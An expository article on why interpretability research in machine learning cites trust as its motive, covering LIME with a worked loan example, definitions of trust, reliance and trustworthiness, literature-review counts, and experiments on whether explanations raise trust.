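# Trust as the motive for interpretability research in machine learning

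## What it means to explain a model and to trust one

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that builds and tests ways of making machine-learning models, or their outputs, understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a program that turns inputs into outputs by a rule that a training procedure fitted to many past examples, rather than one a programmer wrote. People can read a short rule, but not one made of millions of numbers, as in a large neural network. Researchers call such a model a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Papers in the field often give trust as the reason for the work. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that these papers seldom work out what trust in a model is or how an explanation would produce it.

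### An accurate model that nobody dared to use

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project at several institutions that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one of two datasets, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up one weighted term per feature. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) The project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on real patients.

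The problem was discovered in a rule-based model, which was less accurate than the neural networks but which people could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the pattern to send asthmatics home would have put them in danger. The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned this pattern too. A good test score didn't show that the networks were safe, since the test patients came from the same records and had received the same care.

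The researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma problem in the networks, such as removing asthma as a feature, but they had no way to find out what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, a hospital using the networks might have sent them home as well. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but a person could find its weight on asthma and change the sign.

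### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is simple enough in form for a person to follow how it reaches its output. Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with an interpretable additive model, whose risk score is the sum of separate curves, one for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. On data from 14,199 patients it did slightly better than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843), and a doctor can look at every curve. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which Caruana and colleagues suspect is the same kind of mistake.

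"Simple enough to follow" can mean several things. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divides transparency, the opposite of being a black box, into three kinds:

- Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, number and calculation has a meaning that a person can put in plain words, as when one branch of a decision tree stands for "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".
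- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a unique solution; for deep neural networks Lipton knew of no such guarantee.

A model can have one kind of transparency without the others. A linear model with thousands of elaborately constructed features has algorithmic transparency, but nobody can simulate it or say what its parts mean. Lipton concludes that linear models and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, and that a big enough decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a weight that is easy to read can be misleading. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

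A post-hoc explanation accounts for a model's output after the fact, without changing the model. It can come from a separate method or from the model itself, and it may be a sentence of reasons, an image with the influential regions highlighted, or a list of similar past cases. Lipton observes that people explain themselves in this way too, and that the process by which a person decides may differ from the process by which they explain the decision. Post-hoc explanation is attractive because the builders of a model give up no accuracy, but the explanation may not match the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output.

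The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled on what counts as an explanation of an automated decision. Its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated the customer's credit too low. The customer had a right to meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The court held that handing over the algorithm would not satisfy that right, but that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might.

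### LIME, step by step

The best-known post-hoc method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), changes inputs in this way. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* "Model-agnostic" means that the method only needs to send the model inputs and read its outputs, without access to its internals. To explain a black box $f$'s output for a case $x$, LIME takes four steps.

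1. Vary the input. For a text, LIME deletes random words; for an image, it greys out random patches; for a table of numbers, it draws new values for each feature.
2. Query the model. LIME runs $f$ on every variation $z$ and records the output.
3. Weight the samples by closeness. Each variation gets the weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from $x$ and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls off.
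4. Fit a small linear model $g$, with a fixed maximum number of features, that makes the weighted squared error as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $z'$ represents $z$ in terms people understand, such as which words are present. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation.

Suppose a bank's model turns an applicant's income and existing debts into a score between 0 and 1, and the bank lends if the score is 0.50 or above. An applicant with an income of €40,000 and debts of €15,000 scores 0.40, so the bank refuses the loan. Real runs use thousands of samples, but this example uses six to keep the arithmetic short. One unit of distance is €10,000 of income or €5,000 of debt.

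| Income | Debts | Model's score | Distance | Weight, σ = 1 | Weight, σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40,000 | €15,000 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| €50,000 | €15,000 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| €30,000 | €15,000 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| €40,000 | €20,000 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| €40,000 | €10,000 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| €70,000 | €15,000 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.0001 | 0.37 |

With $\sigma = 1$ the best-fitting linear model is

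$$g = 0.40 + 0.09\,a - 0.19\,b$$

where $a$ counts steps of €10,000 in income above the applicant's own and $b$ counts steps of €5,000 in debt. That is something a loan officer can pass on. Near this applicant, €5,000 less debt is worth about twice as much as €10,000 more income, and it would have been enough to get the loan: $g$ gives 0.59 and the model itself 0.60.

The explanation $g$ holds only near the case it explains. At an income of €70,000, $g$ gives 0.67, while the model $f$ gives 0.10 for reasons nobody can see. Ribeiro and colleagues accept this limit and ask for local fidelity, meaning that $g$ should behave like $f$ near the case. They note that features that matter locally may not matter globally.

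It is harder to decide how large the neighbourhood should be. With $\sigma = 3$, the distant sample has some weight, and the coefficient on income changes from +0.09 to −0.03. The applicant would now learn that a higher income counts slightly against a loan, even though the model and the six scores are the same. Molnar, in the textbook chapter *LIME*, considers choosing the neighbourhood size the method's biggest problem. The standard software sets the width at 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, which is about 1.06 for two features, and Molnar can find no reason for the 0.75. His best advice is to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense.

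### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a prediction and trusting a model. Trusting a prediction means being confident enough in one output to act on it. Trusting a model means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use. A loan officer assessing one applicant must decide whether to trust a prediction, while a bank choosing a scoring system must decide whether to trust a model.

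"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, illustrates the difference between trusting a prediction and trusting a model with a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Most of the classifier's predictions on such posts are correct, so a user can usually rely on one of them, but the classifier will not work well on text from other sources.

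To help people decide whether to trust a whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues propose showing them a small set of explained predictions, chosen to cover the features that matter across many cases. Because this is a sample, a person who looks at ten explanations may still miss a pattern like the one for asthma if none of the ten cases involves a patient with asthma. Ribeiro and colleagues also ran experiments in which non-experts used explanations to choose between classifiers.

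### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lipton lists several things that trust in a model could mean: confidence that it will perform well, a feeling of ease with a model one understands, confidence that it will serve its real purpose and not only the one it was trained for, and willingness to hand over control. If trust means willingness to hand over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If it errs only where people err too, handing over control does not increase the expected number of mistakes.

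Most researchers on trust in AI start from one of two older definitions, which are compared in *Trust Us*, a study of the two papers that the field cites most often for the term. One comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect that party to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. They distinguish trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but no employee will trust that boss with bad news. They attribute trustworthiness to the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. They also limit the definition to parties who act with volition, so it is not obvious that it applies to software.

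The other definition comes from research on autopilots and industrial control systems. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in an uncertain situation where the individual has something to lose. The agent may be a person or a machine. Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). The bank's test results are evidence about performance, and an explanation adds evidence about process.

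Defining trust as an attitude is close to defining it as a willingness, and people confuse the two. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, credit Lee and See with Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. *Trust Us* connects the two by treating willingness as the result of a person weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. In what follows, trust means a person's attitude of confidence in a system under risk.

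Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Lee and See put it at the end of a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to actions, with other influences along the way. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. People also rely on systems they don't trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study of where students turn for help, students described AI as "terrible at math" but used it anyway because they had nobody else to ask at two in the morning.

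Confusing trust with reliance has made the research harder to interpret. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments intended to measure trust. One counted how often people followed the machine's prediction, and reported that explanations increased trust. The other used a questionnaire and found no effect of explanations on trust. The results are compatible because the first experiment measured reliance, which is a behavior, and only the second measured the attitude of trust.

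Trustworthiness, unlike trust and reliance, is a property of the system, and it is what makes trust in the system warranted. Jacovi and colleagues tie it to a stated "contract", meaning any behaviour that the user counts on. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. The same loan model may be trustworthy for ranking applicants by risk but not for treating two groups of applicants alike. Trust and trustworthiness can each occur without the other.

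| | The model is trustworthy | The model is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| People trust it | They use a sound model and benefit from it. | Overtrust, which leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. |
| People do not trust it | Undertrust, which leads to disuse. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. | They keep a faulty model away from decisions, as the pneumonia project did with its neural networks. |

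Trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, and trust is calibrated when its level matches how trustworthy the system is. Lee and See add a second requirement, resolution, which means that trust should change when the system's capability changes. A loan officer who has the same moderate confidence in every score may be well calibrated on average but unable to tell which scores to question. The corresponding ideal for behaviour is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Overreliance means accepting outputs that are wrong.

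A user can also trust a model to the right degree by luck. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a user who trusts an accurate model because its interface looks expensive. If the model got worse but the interface stayed the same, the user would still trust it. They call trust "warranted" only when the model's trustworthiness causes it, so this user's trust is unwarranted. By that standard, trust is also unwarranted when it comes only from finding an explanation pleasant.

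### Five positions

Researchers and philosophers disagree about what explanations have to do with trust, and they hold five main positions.

- Explanations build trust: people who can see the reasons for a model's outputs will trust it more, a claim that goes by the name of the explainability-trust hypothesis in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the experiments.
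- Trust should follow trustworthiness: an explanation does its job when it raises trust in a model that deserves it and lowers trust in a model that does not.
- Tested reliability is enough: a model that has performed well in tests resembling its actual use has earned people's confidence, whether or not anyone can say how it works.
- Machines are relied on and people are trusted: whoever trusts can suffer betrayal, a machine cannot betray anyone, and so trust properly goes to the people who build and run the machine.
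- Developers must see inside a model: tests and after-the-fact accounts leave open what a network will do in situations that nobody has tried, so its developers need mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to find the computations inside a trained network and their causal role in its behaviour.

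## What the literature reviews say about trust as a motive

All five positions respond to the claim, which many papers make in passing, that people need to understand a model before they can trust it. Several groups of researchers have counted how often the papers in their reviews give trust as a reason for interpretability. Building trust was a stated goal in 45% of the papers in one review and 7% in another. Most of the gap probably comes from which papers the reviewers chose to read.

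### Lists and quotations

Lipton did not count papers, but in 2016 he sorted their reasons for wanting interpretable models into five kinds:

- Trust, in any of its several senses.
- Causality. Researchers hope that the associations a model has learned, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, will suggest causes that they can test by experiment.
- Transferability. Users want to know whether a model will still work when conditions change, including changes that the model itself brings about. Borrowers can raise their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits, which improves their debt ratio on paper but makes them no more likely to repay.
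- Informativeness. Sometimes people want help with a decision more than they want the decision itself. Lipton compares this to a doctoral student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper. The name of a conference is not much use to the student without the reasons.
- Fair and ethical decisions. Courts use models to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and a good accuracy score is no assurance that such a model doesn't discriminate by race.

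Lipton lists trust first among the motives for interpretability but does not rank it above the others. He also found that few papers explained precisely what they meant by interpretability or why it mattered.

*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) gives eight motives. The first five come from Lipton's list, in the same order. The other three are accountability, the ability to adjust a model, and the use of explanations to check qualities that are hard to measure, such as safety. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vilone and Longo, 2020), a review of about 350 articles, calls gaining users' trust "one of the principal reasons" for producing an explanation and cites a single work for this. Neither review reports how many papers give each reason.

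*On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) cites 68 works that connect explainability with trust and quotes 17. Twelve of the quotations make the connection without qualification, such as "In order for humans to trust black-box methods, we need explainability". The other five are more careful, for example that comparative explanations "could help establish a more appropriate level of trust". Kästner and colleagues themselves doubt that explanations reliably increase trust. Their collection is good evidence that researchers commonly make the connection, but it doesn't show what share of works make it, because the paper didn't count those that don't.

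### Four counts

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 58 papers about interpretability systems or the people who use them, with at least two researchers coding each paper. Building trust was the most common goal, appearing in 26 papers. Debugging or improving a model was a goal in 21, as was justifying actions that a model had influenced. Complying with standards or regulations was a goal in 17, and understanding the model was a goal in 16.

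Trust was the most popular goal in the papers that Suresh and colleagues reviewed. They also looked for the specific tasks that people would carry out with an explanation. Only five papers mentioned judging whether a given prediction is reliable, and only five mentioned learning a model's strengths and limitations. A person would need to do both to know when to trust a model.

Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, reviewed 172 papers on responsible AI that discuss trust in some detail, and sorted them by which of Australia's eight AI ethics principles the discussion concerned. They found that 108 papers discussed trust in connection with transparency and explainability, and only 23 in connection with reliability and safety, which is odd if trust is confidence that a system will work as intended. Many of the papers assumed that explainability would "build trust", usually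 without evidence.

In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) screened 235 papers containing the word "trustworthiness" from two AI ethics conferences. They kept the 43 that contribute to understanding trustworthiness and listed what motivated each one. Trust motivated 24 papers, regulations and guidelines 22, and accuracy three. Papers about trustworthiness are very likely to mention trust, so the count of 24 is weak evidence about interpretability research in general. Transparency came up as a part of trustworthiness in 21 of the 43 papers and reliability in three, which matches the preference that Duenser and Douglas found.

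In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) write that several authors regard trustworthiness as the primary aim of an explainable model, citing two papers. But their table of goals has only nine references for trustworthiness, compared with 111 for informativeness, 50 for transferability and 31 for accessibility, which means letting people without technical training take part in developing a model. The table covers 134 different works, many of them listed under more than one goal. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge that papers that mention trust as a purpose are not a large share of recent work.

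| Review | Works counted | How the reviewers chose them | Works that count for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | 58 | Papers on interpretability that discuss its users | 26 (45%) name building trust as a goal |
| Duenser and Douglas | 172 | Papers on responsible AI that discuss trust | 108 (63%) discuss it in connection with transparency and explainability |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | 43 | Papers on trustworthiness from two AI ethics conferences | 24 (56%) have trust as a motive |
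| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | 134 | Works on explaining models, many of them technical | 9 (7%) have trustworthiness as a goal |

### Why one count is so low

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat "confidence" as a separate goal from trustworthiness, so some papers about trust might be in the confidence row. This makes little difference. By confidence they mean something close to stability, a property of the model. The confidence row has 15 references, two of which are also in the trustworthiness row. Merging the rows gives 22 of the 134 works, or 16%, still fewer than for accessibility.

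Many papers open with one aim and then pursue another. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) begins its case for interpretability with people's need to trust a model, and concludes that its approach is a key part of making machine learning more trustworthy. The argument in between is mostly about flexibility. If an explanation method works with any model, developers can choose the most accurate model and later replace it without teaching users a new kind of explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list this paper under the goals of transferability, informativeness and accessibility, but not trustworthiness. They list "Why Should I Trust You?", which the same three researchers published in the same year about the same method, under all four.

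The abstract of a paper on medicine, *What do we need to build explainable AI systems* (Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues, 2017), ends with the hope that explainable AI will "facilitate transparency and trust". This paper, too, appears in the table only under transferability, informativeness and accessibility.

These two cases show that the table leaves out some papers that give trust as a reason. It also omits Lipton from the row for causality, although he has a section on it, and one of the two papers that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite for trustworthiness as the primary aim is not in the table at all. The figure of nine is therefore too low, by an unknown amount.

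The choice of papers probably matters more than the coding. Suresh and colleagues left out papers that introduced a new technique without discussing who would use it. Such papers fill much of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' table, including many on extracting readable rules from neural networks and other black boxes. The reviewers observe that nearly all the rule-extraction papers justify the work as a way to get a simpler picture of what a model does, which they count as informativeness. Researchers who write about users have to say what the users will gain, and trust is an obvious answer, but a rule-extraction paper can be complete without discussing users. Testing this explanation would require applying one coding scheme to both sets of papers.

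### Where the motive comes from

The idea is older than the present field. Lipton cites a 1998 paper that already presented interpretability as a way to create trust. Several later developments may have helped make trust a standard reason for interpretability research, though the evidence is better for some than for others.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, gave the field its best-known statement of purpose. Its 2016 call for proposals asked for models and explanations that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Because the goal is appropriate trust, a good explanation will sometimes lower a user's trust. An update on the DARPA programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), listed questions that users have for a system, including "When do you succeed?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust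 you?" A user who knew the answers could decide when to rely on the system.

Other researchers picked up DARPA's wording. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues start their own definition of explainable AI from it, though they object that it leaves out every purpose except understanding and trust. One of the careful quotations in Kästner and colleagues' collection is DARPA's sentence with small changes. It is harder to show that the programme caused the growth in research. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' chart of publications shows interest in explanation techniques spreading only from 2017, the year the programme's research began, but deep learning was also spreading then and would have created a demand for explanations without DARPA.

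Gunning and Aha kept the word "appropriately" in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, but Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) dropped it when the programme ended in 2021, describing its goal as enabling users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. They may have left the word out only for brevity, but without it the goal becomes trust itself rather than appropriate trust.

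Getting people to use AI was a motive from the beginning. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016) reported DARPA's view that people will not make full use of AI until they trust it not to fail. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), by participants in the DARPA programme, describes the programme's core goal as enabling the use of the most advanced models without loss of performance, and mentions the difficulty of "getting humans to accept and trust AI". Burkart and Huber likewise call trust and acceptance necessary for deploying a model.

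Kästner and colleagues distinguish two reasons for wanting people to trust a system. A company may want more customers, whether or not its product is any good, while a society may want reliable technology to receive the trust it deserves. An explanation that exposes a serious fault and puts users off fails the company's aim but serves the society's. Suresh and colleagues found papers in which explanations were meant to persuade the user, but they left persuasion out of their list of needs because it was the company's need, not the user's. So there is good evidence that some people want explanations in order to get AI adopted. The counts don't separate this motive from the wish for appropriate trust, so they don't show which is more common.

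The reviews also give reasons from law and policy. Vilone and Longo hold that Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation introduces a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Burkart and Huber write more cautiously that the regulation could require explanations. Lipton points out that such a right would be useful only if the explanation rested on falsifiable claims and the person could contest the decision if those claims were false. This has little to do with trust. Someone refused a loan may want an explanation precisely because they do not trust the decision, and the right would be worth having even if explanations never increased anyone's trust.

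Policy on "trustworthy AI" is more closely connected to trust. Mehrotra and colleagues include the 2019 work of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI among the rules that researchers want to follow. Duenser and Douglas cite an analysis of 36 sets of AI principles in which transparency and explainability form one of eight recurring themes. This language plausibly encourages researchers to present explanation methods as contributions to trust, since it lets them connect a technical project to a public goal. The reviews show only that papers cite such policies, not whether the policies prompted the research or served to justify it afterwards.

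Trust recurs as a motive partly because papers repeat stock phrases, so the number of papers that mention it is a poor guide to how many researchers have thought about it. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, a paper about programs that work out sequences of actions, cite DARPA's programme and give trust, interaction and transparency as the three main reasons for explainable AI. Kästner and colleagues quote a sentence with the same wording, and Vilone and Longo gave much the same three reasons in 2020. Kästner and colleagues also quote a statement that increasing users' trust is "among the listed motivations for the explanations". Those words appear again four years later in Mehrotra and colleagues' review, although the papers it covers are about trustworthiness and many of them do not offer explanations.

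### What interpretability stands in for

Lipton infers from the demand for interpretability that people care about something a model's test score leaves out. A researcher can score a model using only its predictions and the correct answers, however opaque the model is. If that score covered everything people care about, they would have no reason to ask for an interpretation as well.

Lipton concludes that interpretations serve aims that people consider important but find hard to state formally. For example, an employer who uses a model to choose staff wants productive employees, and also wants the choice to be ethical and legal. Developers can train a model to predict productivity if they have a measure of it, but they can't easily write ethics as a number for the model to maximise. In other cases, the conditions of use differ from those in the test data, as they would have for the asthma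 patients in the pneumonia project.

Burkart and Huber use a similar idea, taken from earlier work, to decide which systems need explaining. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems have worked for years without giving explanations. Engineers understand the problem well enough to describe it precisely, and avoiding collisions is all the system has to do. A tool that assesses the risk that someone will commit a crime should be fair as well as accurate, and fairness is much harder to define completely.

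Researchers may use "trust" as a catch-all for confidence that a model will also do well on things nobody has measured, which would explain why the word comes up so often and why it is so hard to count. This is an inference from Lipton's argument that he does not draw himself. One researcher may write "trust" where another writes "fairness" or "transferability" about the same worry. For example, the pneumonia study is about a model that was accurate but too risky to use on patients, yet Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list it under transferability and informativeness, not trustworthiness.

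The argument gives a reason why people ask for interpretations, but it doesn't follow that interpretations provide what is missing. An employer who worries about discrimination might receive a list of the features that influenced each decision and still not know whether the model discriminates. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to test it with the people who are supposed to use it.

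### How many papers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, examined how often researchers test explainability with people. They searched a large publication database for English-language papers with phrases such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract, and found 18,254. Of these, 253 also had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. They set aside 16 that were off topic and read the other 237, with three people scoring each paper. The researchers had run a study with people in 128 of these papers but not in the other 109. Some of those who hadn't run one thought their model needed no test because it was explainable by design. Others had only compared its output with labels that people had supplied.

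Suh and colleagues read 237 papers whose abstracts suggested that people took part in testing, and nearly half had no such study. That finding is reliable because it comes from reading the papers themselves. The headline figure of 0.7% (128 of 18,254 papers) is much less reliable, because for about 18,000 of the papers it depends on a search of titles and abstracts alone.

That search could easily miss studies, so the 128 is a minimum. An abstract matched only if it had a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not one of the words, so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study", a very common name for this kind of experiment, would not match. Neither would one that said "we recruited 200 participants", or one for a paper that described the experiment only in its body.

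The total of 18,254 has problems too. It includes work that uses explanations to make scientific discoveries, for which Suh and colleagues agree that user testing may be unnecessary. It also leaves out papers in which "interpretability" appears without "AI" or "machine learning" beside it.

Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine of every ten human studies, only 7% of the papers would have tested their methods on people. But the factor of ten is only an illustration, and the true error could be larger. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five included an evaluation with users, nearly thirty times the rate Suh and colleagues report. The two reviews cover different papers, so the higher figure does not refute the lower one, but it does make "fewer than 1%" a doubtful description of the field. Even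 one in five is low for research that so often promises to help people.

A keyword search also can't show what the studies measured. Suh and colleagues report that many of the evaluations they read consisted mainly of asking participants whether they found a method explainable, or having them compare it with an obviously worse one. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not give the number of participants, and some had only two or three experts. Suh and colleagues did not count how many of the studies measured trust.

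## The view that explanations build trust

Kästner and colleagues named the explainability-trust hypothesis and gave it its usual wording: "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder." A stakeholder is anyone who uses a system or is affected by its outputs. Trust in this sense is an attitude, so the most direct evidence comes from studies that ask people how much they trust a system. When researchers add explanations and ask again, trust usually rises a little, but sometimes it stays the same or falls.

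### The case for the hypothesis

This view starts from the observation that people don't use systems they don't trust. A hospital gains nothing from an accurate model if its doctors ignore the predictions. Research on older kinds of automation supports this. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* cites a 1996 study by Muir and Moray, in which people used only the automated systems they trusted. In a 1994 study by Lee and Moray, operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves.

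An explanation is supposed to help because users know things about the subject, even if they know nothing about machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists the patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for flu, and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can't check the model's calculations but knows what flu looks like, and so can judge whether these reasons are sensible. If they are, the doctor has grounds for trust that the prediction alone did not provide.

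On this view, a model that has sensible reasons for its answer can deserve some trust even when the answer is wrong. An image classifier mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME's explanation highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. Ribeiro and colleagues think this explanation should increase trust in the classifier, because it shows that the mistake was reasonable.

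### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested what happens when a classifier's reasons for its predictions are bad. They trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

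The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, which were correct except for a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions.

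| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations lowered trust in a bad model, as they should. This is evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis, that seeing a model's reasons makes people trust it more. But it supports the idea behind the hypothesis, because the students seem to have compared those reasons with what they knew about wolves. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* points out that the LIME paper nevertheless describes the general benefit of explanations as "getting humans to trust" machine learning, which leaves out their use for spotting wrong predictions.

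The experiment was small and had no comparison group that answered twice without explanations, so some students may have noticed the snow only because they looked again. It also didn't include a good classifier, so trust could have fallen because explanations make people more suspicious of every model.

### Ninety studies combined

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combines the results of 90 studies to estimate how strongly explainability and trust are correlated. Atf and Lewis searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 that mention both and got 1,305 results. They excluded those that did not report the statistics they needed.

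The combined correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.19, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust ($0.194^2 \approx 0.038$), and other factors account for the rest. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that showed people their carbon footprints. The users appreciated the details of how the tool calculated the figures, but they trusted it largely because they believed that researchers had made it rather than a company.

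An average of 0.19 can hide large differences between settings, and in this case it does. Atf and Lewis report an $I^2$ of 78%, which means that about 78% of the variation in the studies' results reflects real differences between the studies and the rest is chance. They also report a $\tau^2$ (tau-squared) of 0.009. This is the variance of the true correlations from one setting to another, so their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.009} \approx 0.095$. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie in the range

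$$0.194 \pm 1.96 \times 0.095,$$

or from about 0.01 to 0.38. In some settings, then, explainability has almost nothing to do with trust, while in others the correlation is twice the average. Atf and Lewis give a much narrower range, 0.174 to 0.210, but that is the uncertainty about the average. A developer who wants to know what to expect from one particular system needs the wider range.

Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract, but on the scale they use, correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 are weak and moderate ones start at 0.3. They call the result weak when they first interpret it, then moderate a paragraph later.

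Atf and Lewis are also inconsistent about which studies they included. They excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, yet they say that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust by qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. An interview study would seem to yield a correlation only if its researchers turned the answers into numbers. They also describe 17 of the studies as being about data governance and ethics, which seems to have little to do with how an explanation affects a user. A smaller problem is that the paper gives the main result a z-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 17.1 in one place and 7.68 in another. Only the higher value fits the range of 0.174 to 0.210; the lower one would give a range of about 0.14 to 0.24. The average correlation is clearly above zero with either value.

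Even without these problems, a correlation would be limited evidence for the hypothesis. People may judge a system's explanations more kindly because they already trust the system. Atf and Lewis also distinguish "trust enforcement", where a company presents selected facts to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", where people get all the relevant information and decide for themselves, but their figure covers both.

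### Experiments in which trust rose

Experiments can test whether an explanation changes trust, because the researchers control who sees it. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports an experiment run in August 2026 with 128 people. They saw the kind of charts that LIME and similar methods produce, for seven models that predicted such things as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart twice, once alone and once beside an explanation of it written by a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they understood how the predictive model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

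With the text, the average rating rose from 3.61 to 3.96 for understanding and from 3.76 to 4.01 for trust. Trust rose for all seven models, although the increase for one could be due to chance. The charts were already explanations, so the experiment measured what a readable explanation adds to one that many people find hard to read.

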